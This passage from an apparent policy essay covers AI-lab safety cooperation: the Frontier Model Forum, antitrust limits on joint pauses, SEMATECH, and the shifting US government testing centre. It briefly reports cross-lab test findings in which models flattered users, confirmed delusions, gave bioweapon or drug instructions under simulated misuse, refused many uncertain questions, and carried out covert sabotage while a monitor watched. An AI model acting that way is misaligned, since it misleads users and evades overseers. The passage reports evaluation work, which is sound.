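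| Accidents and near misses | Others avoid the same mistake | Embarrassment and possible lawsuits |
| Test methods and results | Companies can compare their models | Results may reveal a coming product |
| Computing power | Smaller laboratories can run expensive tests | The giver could use it for its own products |
| Access to models | A second team may find what the first missed | Trade secrets and terms of use |
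| A promise to pause | Everyone gets time to investigate a danger | Possibly an illegal agreement to limit output |

### The Frontier Model Forum as intermediary

Companies can cooperate directly or through a body they set up together. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. According to the Forum's *Our mission*, members' fees fund the organisation, and it does not lobby. It is organised as a business association under American tax law.

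Chris Meserole, the executive director, runs the Frontier Model Forum under a board. The Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists one board member from each of the six member companies, and four of these board members have job titles in policy or public affairs. The board has no seat for a government, an independent researcher or the public. This is normal for a business association, but it means that no board member is responsible for objecting when all six companies would rather not disclose something.

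To join, a company must show that it can build or deploy frontier models, have a documented record of safety work, and intend to contribute. For this purpose, a frontier model is one that outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. This definition admits companies slightly behind the leaders but excludes most of the industry. Two signatories of the White House Accord, xAI and Nvidia, were not among the six members listed in the annual report.

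The Forum's operating revenue rose from $2 million in the 2024 financial year to $3 million in 2025, or about $500,000 per member. The nuclear industry's INPO had a budget of about $3 million per member in 2007. The Forum needs less because it mostly writes guidance and passes on information, while INPO inspects power stations. But the Forum could not afford to inspect its members on its current budget.

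By the end of July 2026, the Frontier Model Forum had published 18 briefs and five longer technical reports on subjects such as biological risk thresholds, outside assessments and the security of AI agents. Its *Publications* page lists no report on whether members follow this advice.

The Forum also supports research through the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million scheme that began in late 2023. The four founding companies contributed, as did the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and the investor Jaan Tallinn. The fund gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round of grants and more than $5.2 million to 11 in its second, in November 2025. One grant helped SecureBio, a non-profit, build the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions about practical problems in virus research, many with original photographs. Safety teams, regulators and academics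 can use the test.

An outside organisation, the Meridian Institute, managed the fund at first. In June 2025 it announced that it was closing down, and the Forum took over. The Forum, which is the companies' own association, now chooses who receives money to build tests of the companies' models. There is no evidence that this has affected a grant, and the Forum's staff may well know better than a general-purpose manager which research is urgent. But researchers who hope for a second grant have a new reason to soften criticism of the companies. Giving outside reviewers the final say on grants would remove most of that worry at little cost.

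### The information-sharing agreement of March 2025

On 28 March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had signed a voluntary agreement to share sensitive information about frontier AI. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* describes three categories:

| Category | What it covers | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vulnerabilities | Flaws that could undermine a model's safety, security or intended working | Jailbreaks, poisoned training data |
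| Threats | Attempts to get unauthorised access to models or manipulate them | Likely attackers, their methods, technical traces of an attack |
| Capabilities of concern | Abilities that could cause large-scale harm | Help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, models acting autonomously |

Suppose Anthropic finds a prompt that gets Claude to give dangerous laboratory instructions. It can report the prompt to the other members through the Forum's confidential system. Google and OpenAI can then try the prompt on their own models, block it if it works, and look for similar attempts by their users. They don't need to know how Anthropic trained Claude. Reporting a capability of concern is more delicate, because competitors may learn from the report that Anthropic has a model that can do something theirs can't.

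Members receive the information shared under this agreement, although the Frontier Model Forum's founding mandate also mentions governments, universities and civil society. The Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 announced a plan to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier companies, and promised further channels to governments and others only "as needed".

In the update, the Forum reports that members have shared information in all three categories, including collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. It says the exchange helped companies make their models safer, and that the Forum used it to write guidance and build test data on requests that could serve either harmless or harmful ends. It also says its system protects intellectual property and complies with antitrust law.

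Outsiders can't check much of this. The update doesn't give the number of reports, cite a flaw that a company fixed because of a rival's warning, or indicate whether all six members contributed. If one company reads everything and sends nothing, the other five may notice, but regulators and customers can't. The Forum could publish the number of reports in each category, the number of members that sent any, and the typical time to a fix, none of which would help an attacker.

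One use of the channel has better outside evidence and an obvious commercial motive. In April 2026 the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reported that the three companies were using the Forum to detect adversarial distillation. Distillation means training a new model on the outputs of a stronger one, which costs far less than building a comparable model from scratch, and it is adversarial when done without permission. OpenAI confirmed that it took part, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment. Copying is partly a safety problem, because the copy may lack the original's safeguards. It also costs American laboratories billions of dollars a year, according to an unnamed person's account of official estimates. Cooperation came easily here, which fits the theory, but we can learn little from it about whether members would share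 a finding that hurt their own sales.

Reports are also more useful if recipients know which to read first. The Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* presents a scale for this purpose, open to public comment until 21 December 2026. The scale rates a jailbreak on how much ability it unlocks, how wide a range of tasks it covers, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to discover.

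### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

Two laboratories can also cooperate without an intermediary. In early summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to run their own safety tests on each other's public models, and both published their findings on 27 August. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both companies relaxed some safeguards outside the models, such as filters, for the tests.

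The companies looked for different things. According to Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues' *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (2025), Anthropic studied flattery of users, whistleblowing, self-preservation, help with misuse, and the ability to undermine safety tests and oversight. Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?* reports that OpenAI's tests covered resistance to jailbreaks, invented facts, deceptive behaviour, and whether a model keeps to higher-ranking instructions when a user contradicts them.

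None of the models seemed seriously misaligned, Techzine (2025) reports, but each company's models had weaknesses:

- OpenAI's o3 behaved most robustly. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with simulated misuse, and sometimes gave detailed instructions for making drugs or biological weapons.
- The Claude models were more cautious about misuse, but they regularly flattered users and sometimes confirmed their delusions.
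- Claude refused to answer up to 70% of questions when it was uncertain. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini answered more often, which gave them more chances to be wrong.
- In SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can carry out a hidden harmful task while a monitor watches, Claude models succeeded more often at subtle sabotage, VentureBeat reports.

These scores are now out of date, since both companies have replaced the models several times. Even in 2025 they didn't support a ranking, because the companies designed the exercise to find worrying behaviour and built many scenarios around unusual situations. Each laboratory was also working with unfamiliar systems. Anthropic left out o3-pro because it did not work with the interface that Anthropic's testing tools supported best. OpenAI reached Claude through the public interface and mostly used its reasoning mode.

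The restriction to released models was a bigger limitation, because a rival's warning is most valuable before launch. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that the companies may have avoided unreleased models for fear of regulators, but a wish to protect trade secrets would explain the restriction equally well.

It is also unclear whether the tests changed either company's decisions. In its account, OpenAI noted that GPT-5, which it had launched in the meantime, flattered users less and invented fewer facts. OpenAI was presumably working on those problems already, so the improvement can't be attributed to Anthropic's findings. The exercise did show that two direct competitors could give each other special access and publish unflattering results without a government or industry body arranging it.

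Shortly after the tests, Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access in a dispute over its terms of use. Both companies said the dispute had nothing to do with the joint tests, and no evidence contradicts them. Still, a safety tester who depends on a commercial account can lose access for commercial reasons. A separate testing agreement, with its own dates and grounds for termination, would protect against that.

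Felstead's March 2026 survey of the field included only one example of two laboratories testing each other's models, the 2025 exercise. It isn't publicly clear whether they have repeated it. A one-time pilot shows that the laboratories can carry out the tests they agreed to, but it gives neither one reason to expect that the other will test its next model.

### Why antitrust law worries the laboratories

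Antitrust law exists to stop competitors from cooperating at their customers' expense. In the United States, the main rule for agreements between competitors is section 1 of the Sherman Act, which forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing, as illegal per se, whatever the companies' reasons. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the agreement's benefits for competition against the harm.

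Felstead identifies four kinds of conduct that could cause trouble in safety work:

- **Limiting output.** Laboratories agree to delay a model or to withhold one of its abilities.
- **Fixing prices.** They agree on a minimum price for their safest models, perhaps to pay for safety research.
- **Dividing the market.** One takes business customers and another takes consumers, to avoid duplicated work.
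- **Exchanging sensitive information.** They tell each other about release dates, prices or product plans, which may let them coordinate without ever making an agreement.

Safety testing needs none of the first three, and careful companies can usually avoid the fourth. A coordinated pause is the hard case because limiting output is its whole purpose. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed such a scheme in 2023. If a model fails a test for dangerous abilities, its developer pauses work on it and notifies the others. They pause work on similar models too, and everyone resumes only after meeting agreed safety thresholds. Felstead finds that the legal risk depends heavily on who makes the promise to whom:

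| Version of the scheme | How it works | Antitrust risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Voluntary | Each company decides alone, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Contract between companies | Each promises the others that it will pause | High, probably as an illegal limit on output |
| Shared auditor | Each signs separately with one auditor, and pauses if any company's model fails | Still significant, though objective tests would help the defence |
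| Legal requirement | A law or regulation orders the pause | None |

Felstead thinks most other safety collaboration would probably survive an antitrust case. But the prospect of a case can deter a company even if it expects to win. Suppose a joint test is worth $2 million to a laboratory, and a case would cost it $50 million in fees, delay and reputation even if it won. The test stops being worthwhile once the chance of a case reaches 4%. A laboratory's own gain from shared safety work is often small, so even a low risk of a case can outweigh it.

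The risk became harder to estimate in December 2024, when the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which share the enforcement of antitrust law, withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors. The guidelines had described "safety zones" in which the agencies would normally not intervene. The agencies asked for comments on a replacement in February 2026 but had not issued one by July, according to *The “Safety” Cartel*, a commentator's newsletter.

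On 18 September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) in a California federal court. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow the improvement of competing products (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). They want an injunction and treble damages (three times the loss they can prove).

The plaintiffs rely almost entirely on public statements. They have no leaked emails and do not claim that the safety concerns are fake. Six days earlier, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had called for slower AI development and said that some safety conversations between companies would need a narrow antitrust waiver. OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company would not wait for one, and a colleague then confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs present the request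 for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk. A court may reject these allegations, but the complaint gives company lawyers a reason to advise against even asking in public what is lawful.

### Whether the laboratories need an exemption

Felstead proposes four ways to reduce the uncertainty. One is for Congress to extend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which already guarantees the rule of reason for qualifying joint research. For projects that notify the government, the act also limits damages to the actual loss and can allow recovery of legal fees if they win. It excludes agreements to restrict output, so Felstead would add an exception for pauses with a specific safety trigger, a time limit and a transparent, reviewable process.

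His second proposal is an exemption for sharing information about frontier AI risks, modelled on a 2015 law that lets companies exchange information about cyber threats. The other two proposals need no legislation. The agencies could write new guidelines that cover safety research, and a laboratory could ask the Justice Department for a business review, in which the department says how it would respond to a particular plan. The old safety zones would not help much, because they covered only collaborators whose combined market share was no more than 20%, or research with at least three independent rivals.

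Many antitrust specialists think an exemption is unnecessary. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* collects the views of four current and former officials. Jonathan Kanter, who used to run the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that legitimate safety work needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. Stanley Woodward, who runs the division now, has offered a meeting to any frontier laboratory with a concern. Lina Khan, a former head of the FTC, says existing laws can deal with dangerous products. Her successor, Andrew Ferguson, fears that the leading companies would use regulation combined with an exemption to keep competitors out, which he calls "moat-digging".

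The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) surveyed a panel of experts in November 2026. Most opposed a formal antitrust exemption but thought guidance would help. One pointed to a long history of industries using safety to justify standards that restricted competition. Another doubted that a court could weigh safety against lost competition, and cited a 1978 Supreme Court decision against the National Society of Professional Engineers. The society had banned competitive bidding, arguing that low bids led to unsafe buildings, and the court rejected that defence. The Chamber published the answers without names or a count, so they show the range of opinion better than how common each view was.

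*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the AI companies' request for an antitrust exemption a ruse and proposes structured safety talks instead. Lawmakers and smaller technology companies worry that a waiver would strengthen the largest firms, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. PYMNTS describes the request as a narrow waiver for joint safety standards, but Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that companies sought a broad exemption to allow a coordinated slowdown.

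The two sides of the antitrust debate disagree less than they seem to, because they mostly have different activities in mind. Hardly anyone thinks that telling a rival about a jailbreak is illegal, or that companies should be free to agree on release dates without supervision. In 2014 the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission stated that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to cause antitrust problems. A similar statement about AI would probably be enough to cover the Frontier Model Forum's information exchange and joint testing.

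A pause needs more than agency guidance, because agencies cannot stop private plaintiffs from suing. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that existing protections cover pacing agreements only in part, and that companies would face questions about trade secrets, export controls and duties to shareholders. If a pause is necessary, the safest course is for a government to order it. The decision then rests with a body that doesn't profit from a rival's delay, though this doesn't work if the government refuses.

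### What SEMATECH's members were willing to share

American chip makers faced a similar choice in the 1980s, when they were losing ground to Japanese competitors. In 1987, three years after Congress passed the first version of the joint-research act, 14 of them formed a research consortium called SEMATECH. The federal government contributed about $100 million a year, and the members roughly matched it. Each member paid about 1% of its chip sales, but no less than $1 million and no more than $15 million.

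The members planned to develop better manufacturing methods together, while designing and selling their chips separately. But the companies were reluctant to reveal their methods, which gave them an advantage over one another. The consortium moved much of its effort to the machines and materials that all of them bought from outside suppliers. Better machines helped every member without requiring any of them to open its factory to a rival.

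Some members disliked the change or thought the fees too high for what they got. LSI Logic and Micron left in 1992, and Harris left in 1993. The consortium continued without them, and after 1996 it operated without its federal subsidy.

Sematech's effect is harder to judge, because other things changed at the same time as American chip makers regained market share in the early 1990s. In *Sematech: Purpose and Performance* (1996), Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow used a comparison of members with other American chip firms to estimate that membership led companies to cut their own research spending by about $300 million a year in total. Members may have spent less because they stopped duplicating one another's work and got more from each dollar. In that case, Irwin and Klenow argue, the members should have been willing to fund the consortium themselves, and the public money may have bought no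 extra research.

The same ambiguity would arise if laboratories pooled their safety work. A company that spends less on safety after joining may be avoiding duplication or leaving the work to others, and no one could tell which from spending figures alone. A body that wants to find out should record which tests each company runs before it joins.

SEMATECH's work with machine makers also suggests that AI companies could usefully pool money for the outside groups that build tests, secure computing systems and monitoring tools. The AI Safety Fund already pays some of these groups, but its $12 million over several years is far less than SEMATECH's roughly $200 million a year. The comparison has limits because chip makers had commercial reasons to want better machines, while a laboratory may not want a test that makes its model look worse.

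### Limits on use and other risks

Even lawful cooperation can do harm. Safety research may spread dangerous or commercially valuable abilities. For instance, everyone who receives a report that a model can design a working cyberattack learns that this is possible. Methods for controlling a model better often also make it more useful, so a laboratory that shares them may speed up its rivals.

The usual safeguard is to share less with more distant recipients. In March 2025 the Forum proposed that companies publish some results of biological safety tests, share others only with trusted experts, and keep the rest private. The Forum said in its annual report that a set of about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats, funded by the AI Safety Fund, would be released only after a review of the dangers of publishing it.

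An agreement can also limit how recipients use the information. It might allow a rival's security team to use a report for repairs and tests, but forbid the company to use it to train a new ability or time a launch. Such a rule is hard to enforce because people can't unlearn what they've read. The sender can help by giving the report to a named group of safety staff who don't work on product plans, and by removing details that a repair doesn't require. Mondaq similarly recommends, for antitrust reasons, that companies define the project narrowly, keep commercially sensitive material out, and continue to make their own product decisions.

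Laboratories that use the same safety tests can miss the same dangers. Suppose two laboratories each have a test that misses a certain danger 20% of the time, and the errors are independent. If each model goes through both tests, both miss the danger only 4% of the time. If the laboratories agree on one common test, the miss rate returns to 20%, and their matching results look like confirmation. The true benefit of a second test is smaller, because researchers read the same papers and move between the same companies, so the errors are rarely independent. Laboratories can keep some of that benefit by running private tests alongside the common ones, and by letting a rival choose its own methods, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025.

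Companies can also use membership to look responsible while contributing little, as may have happened in the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme. Confidential exchanges are especially open to this because members can publicise their participation without having to give details. Publishing regular figures on contributions would help, as would a rule expelling any company that contributes nothing for a year.

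Finally, a group of leading companies can shut others out. *The "Safety" Cartel* points out that a company that helps write a safety threshold has some influence over when a competitor's model may pass it. The newsletter's main example is Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave selected partners exclusive access to its Mythos Preview model to find security flaws in important infrastructure. Anthropic had a good reason to keep such a model from the public, but the partners also got something their competitors could not buy. Such arrangements would be easier to defend if the conditions for entry were public and an outsider heard appeals from companies that fail them.

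These last two risks will matter more if the largest laboratories carry out their latest plan, which is to create a standards body. On 15 September 2026 OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on the project, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The body is tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, and the companies hoped to launch it by early 2027. Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that it would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors.

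The model for the new authority is FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers on the industry's behalf. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to belong to FINRA, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it and can overturn its rules. The laboratories first wanted federal oversight for their authority, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration, and they decided to go ahead without federal oversight. Under the September plan, the authority would have no federal supervisor and no announced power to punish members, and three competitors would decide who is qualified to audit them.

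## Giving a government testing body a stable mandate

A standards authority run by three competitors would be easier to trust if a government testing body could check its results. The United States has had such a body in the Commerce Department since 2023, but it has been renamed twice and has had no permanent director since July 2026. By November it had also stopped publishing its research. Britain's institute began at almost the same time, with no more legal power, and still tests models and publishes its findings.

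### What makes a mandate stable

A mandate sets out what a body is for and whom it answers to. Five things help it last:

- **A legal basis.** If a statute, meaning a law passed by the legislature, creates a body, only another statute can abolish it. A president can cancel an executive order, which is an instruction to federal agencies, with a signature.
- **A settled chain of command.** Staff need to know who sets their priorities and who can stop a report.
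- **Lasting leadership.** A director who stays for three months can't see through a project like Zero Energy, which took five months to build.
- **Freedom to publish.** Outsiders can only use or criticise findings that they can read.
- **Agreements that outlast the people who signed them.** A company's promise to share its models should still hold after an election or a change of chief executive.

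Expectations about the future affect cooperation with a testing body, as they do in the repeated game between laboratories. A company that expects the body to disappear next year has less reason to spend this year teaching the body's staff how a model works.

### The founding and the first agreements

After President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, the Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal measurement laboratory more than 120 years old. NIST had scientists and a good reputation with industry, but it doesn't regulate companies. Congress did not pass a law to create the institute.

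On 29 August 2024 the institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes them as a framework for access to major new models before and after release. The institute and the companies would also jointly study how to measure and reduce risks, and the institute planned to work with its British counterpart to give the companies feedback.

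The U.S. AI Safety Institute's agreements covered only two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. They were memoranda of understanding, which are not legally binding (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*). According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), they also did nothing to make the tests public. The agreements therefore never gave the institute the freedom to publish that it later lost.

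Congress considered two bills that year that would have given the institute a firmer basis. The Future of AI Innovation Act in the Senate and the AI Advancement and Reliability Act in the House would each have established a body of this kind in law. Committees approved both, but neither became law before the Congress ended.

### A new name and mission in 2025

President Trump cancelled Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left the following month. The institute survived because the Commerce Secretary could keep it going without the order.

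On 3 June 2025 the new Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that the U.S. AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), the centre would make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified tests for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. It would also assess foreign AI systems, including any hidden ways for an adversary to control them, and represent the United States abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology.

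Lutnick attacked the old institute, complaining that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. But the work changed less than the language did. The centre stayed within NIST, and a month later its staff were finding security holes in ChatGPT Agent. MacKenzie, writing for an advocacy group that favours AI oversight in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, thought the core mission was continuing under a new name and credited support from both parties.

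That reading held up well for almost a year. But the new mission contained a possible conflict. The centre was to be the industry's main government contact and to "enhance" American innovation, while also looking for faults in the industry's products. Staff with both jobs may find it awkward to publish a damaging result about a company their own department is promoting.

### The reversals of 2026

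The trouble began in April 2026, when the White House abruptly asked the centre's leader, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign after only a few days in the job, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by the Hindustan Times. Some officials thought the reason was the administration's feud with Anthropic. If they were right, a dispute with one of the companies the centre was testing had determined who led it.

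At about the same time, Lutnick invited two White House officials, science and technology policy director Michael Kratsios and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, to help manage the centre, according to a CNA report citing The Information. Outsiders learned of the arrangement only in October.

In May the centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing its total to five companies. White House officials told it to take the announcement down while they finished a new executive order. Taking it down removed the official public record of the agreements but did not itself cancel them, and there is no report that any of the three companies withdrew.

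Trump was due to sign a draft of the order on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks, his former AI adviser, raised concerns. He signed a reduced version in private on 2 June, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

About a week later, people familiar with the matter told the Journal that Cairncross and other officials had ordered the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models while they put the order into effect. The centre went on testing models for the government. The dispute behind the halt had at least three sides:

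- Cairncross and the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, wanted security concerns to count for more in the testing of models.
- Other officials resented Cairncross's growing influence and thought that the order gave a new group work that the centre was already doing.
- Sacks and other advisers worried that excessive testing by anyone would delay products.

A national security memorandum from the same week named the security officials who would deal with AI threats and left the centre out.

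The centre's next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July, three months after officials selected him, according to PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* (2026). The head of NIST has since also served as acting director. In August, members of Congress began asking why the public reports had stopped.

### How the voluntary testing framework works

The new order sets up a testing arrangement of its own. In outline, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) provides for four steps:

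1. Security agencies and the Treasury develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks, with a threshold that marks the most capable ones.
2. A company can ask the government whether a model it is developing passes the threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, decides. A model that passes becomes a "covered frontier model".
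3. The company may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before it gives the model to other "trusted partners".
4. The company and the government choose the trusted partners together, so that operators of important infrastructure can use the model early to improve their defences.

The 30 days are a maximum, so a company that hands over its model for two days has still used the framework. They are counted back from the release to trusted partners, which may come well before the public launch. The government therefore sees the model earlier than it would in an ordinary pre-deployment evaluation, but the model may improve or change after the government has finished with it.

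The framework is narrower than the centre's mission because it covers only cyber abilities. A model that helped with biological weapons but was poor at hacking wouldn't qualify. The order also rules out requiring a licence or permission to release a model. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) are in charge and consult the Commerce Department through NIST's director, but the order never mentions the centre.

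The administration finalised the framework in August. It had still not released the text by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Keeping a test secret can make sense, since developers could train a model to do badly on a test they had seen. There seems to be less reason to keep the rules for taking part secret, because without them outsiders can't tell whether a company has followed the framework.

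The Congressional Research Service, which advises American lawmakers, sees several possible gaps in the order. Large developers may decline to take part, the definition of a covered model may be too narrow, or the review may be too short to find a danger. The order also relies on existing funds, so it is unclear who will pay for its new tasks.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) raises a different objection. It argues that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody with the right expertise is placed to catch a mistake. The federation would have research centres that the government already funds, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, do the checking. These centres have secure buildings and take no money from AI developers. The federation also wants NIST to publish the criteria for becoming a trusted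 partner.

This would solve part of the problem without taking much time. The centres would be independent of the companies but not of the Defense Department, which pays for much of their work. They could tell the NSA that its threshold was badly designed, but it would be hard for them to say so publicly.

### The move towards the White House

On 29 September Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The centre is now on its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

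On 12 October, The Information reported that the administration planned a larger change. It would move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official said problems coordinating with the Commerce Department showed that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where the administration makes its AI decisions.

In or shortly before November, White House officials asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of their offices, according to two former government officials who spoke anonymously to the Associated Press for *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Officially, the centre was still an independent division of the Commerce Department.

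At least five people therefore had some claim to direct or coordinate its work: Lutnick, the head of NIST, Kratsios, Cairncross, and Jay Clayton, whose Super Intelligence Force coordinates AI policy across the government. The force's other leaders include the Federal Trade Commission's chairman and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and CBS News reports that they answer to Trump and his chief of staff. It isn't publicly clear who would decide what to do if a tester at the centre found something alarming in December 2026.

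Critics quoted by the Associated Press fear that the White House could alter or tone down findings to please the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research group, thinks that treating model safety as a national security matter encourages secrecy and pushes aside consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

Others think the move could help, because a small unit several levels down in the Commerce Department has trouble getting the president's attention, and one that works beside his advisers may get more influence and perhaps more money. The British case gives this view some support. The Prime Minister saw the Zero Energy findings before publication, and in 2025 the UK institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also became the Prime Minister's adviser on AI. The institute kept publishing, so closeness to the head of government doesn't have to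 stop a testing body from publishing its findings.

The American evidence so far favours the critics, though not decisively. The White House halted public reports and removed a director days into the job. Nobody has identified a finding that officials altered, but with so little published, one would be hard to detect. The hopeful reading will look more plausible if the centre gets a larger budget or publishes an unflattering result about an American company that the president likes.

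### What survived and what the centre lost

The 2024 memoranda with companies have been the most durable part of the arrangement. They were not enforceable in court, but they remained in place through a change of president, the cancellation of an executive order and a new mission for the centre. By May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on unreleased models.

A taskforce called TRAINS also survived. The old institute set it up in late 2024 so that specialists from the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, the NSA and other agencies could help test models for national security risks. It had grown to more than 10 agencies by May 2026, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. Under both arrangements, companies got free expert testing and agencies got to see the models, at little political risk to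 either.

The institute's research consortium is a more doubtful case. NIST founded it to bring together companies that make or use AI, academic and government researchers, and civil society groups in support of safe and trustworthy AI. It grew from about 200 members to about 280, according to FedScoop, a news site on federal technology. In May 2026 NIST dropped "safety" from the consortium's name, called for new members and shifted the focus to innovation and adoption. NIST says the consortium will continue some of its earlier work, with six task groups on measuring and evaluating AI.

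It is difficult to find out what nearly 300 organisations achieved together in those two years. Some members may have joined more for the reputation than to do the work, as in Responsible Care. The consortium may also have helped NIST's staff in ways that were never made public, for example by giving them people to consult on drafts. The new version would be easier to judge if each task group published a yearly list of its finished work.

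The centre lost its public reports, its permanent leadership and a clear role, which may be the hardest of the three to recover. In the Associated Press report, Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology non-profit, asks what government testing is for if the largest companies are also encouraged to build their own evaluation teams and hire outside evaluators, as the White House Accord requires. One answer is that the government can test with classified knowledge of real attackers, and a company can't fire it over an unwelcome result. But the administration hasn't given that answer in any public document, and the June order assigns the classified work to the NSA.

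On the four tests of success, the centre did better up to May 2026 than its troubles suggest, and much worse afterwards. It has survived, at least as an organisation with staff and a budget. The companies seem to have delivered models. In September the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models until American officials had tested them, though it is unclear whether those officials worked at the centre.

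The centre's usable findings included a public evaluation of the Chinese company DeepSeek's models in 2025, which other researchers could read and dispute. Since June 2026 its findings have gone mainly to the government. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports one exception from a partner, the data company Scale, which on 28 October published DualChem, a set of test questions meant to help agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry. DualChem is useful because outsiders can run it themselves, but it doesn't replace the centre's judgement of a particular model.

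The repair of ChatGPT Agent remains the clearest case of the centre changing a decision. The centre may have influenced larger decisions since then, because a classified warning can prompt a minister or a general to act faster than a public report can, but outsiders cannot know whether it has.

### Why companies defended their tester

OpenAI was one of the centre's strongest defenders. It spoke to administration officials about preserving the centre's power, and in a policy blueprint published in June it asked for the centre to have more resources and responsibilities. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, told reporters that the centre could carry out sophisticated testing and already had relationships with the leading companies.

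These reasons are believable. The centre's staff had found real faults in OpenAI's products and reported them privately, and a new team would have to learn how each company works. OpenAI also had less flattering reasons to prefer the centre. Analysts told the Journal that security officials might slow the release of a model they thought risky. The administration had already intervened, requiring Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber abilities, which the centre had no power to do.

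The companies' support may mean that the centre is good at its job, or that it is harmless. A company that wanted a harmless tester would hardly ask the government to give the centre more responsibilities. But OpenAI may have wanted a stronger civilian centre mainly to keep the NSA from taking over, in which case both explanations are true. If a company kept defending the centre after it had recommended delaying that company's launch, that would be stronger evidence that the centre is good at its job, but no such case is public.

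The companies' support also had limited effect. OpenAI's lobbying didn't restore the public reports, and by November the centre still had no permanent director. Companies can help a testing body get started, but they couldn't protect this one from a dispute inside the White House.

### How Britain's institute kept going

Britain's institute grew out of a taskforce that Rishi Sunak's Conservative government set up in 2023. It sits inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Labour kept the institute after winning the July 2024 general election, and it has worked under at least three technology secretaries from the two parties.

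The British institute has also changed its name and aims. In February 2025 the Labour minister Peter Kyle renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would concentrate on serious risks such as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. This was four months before Lutnick's announcement, and the two new missions had much in common. Evidently a testing body can change its name and narrow its mission without disrupting its work.

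Oliver Ilott, a civil servant, was the institute's first director, and Adam Beaumont, who came from the intelligence agency GCHQ, later took over as interim director. The institute kept its technical leaders and stayed in the same department through that change, so projects could continue.

| | US centre | UK institute |
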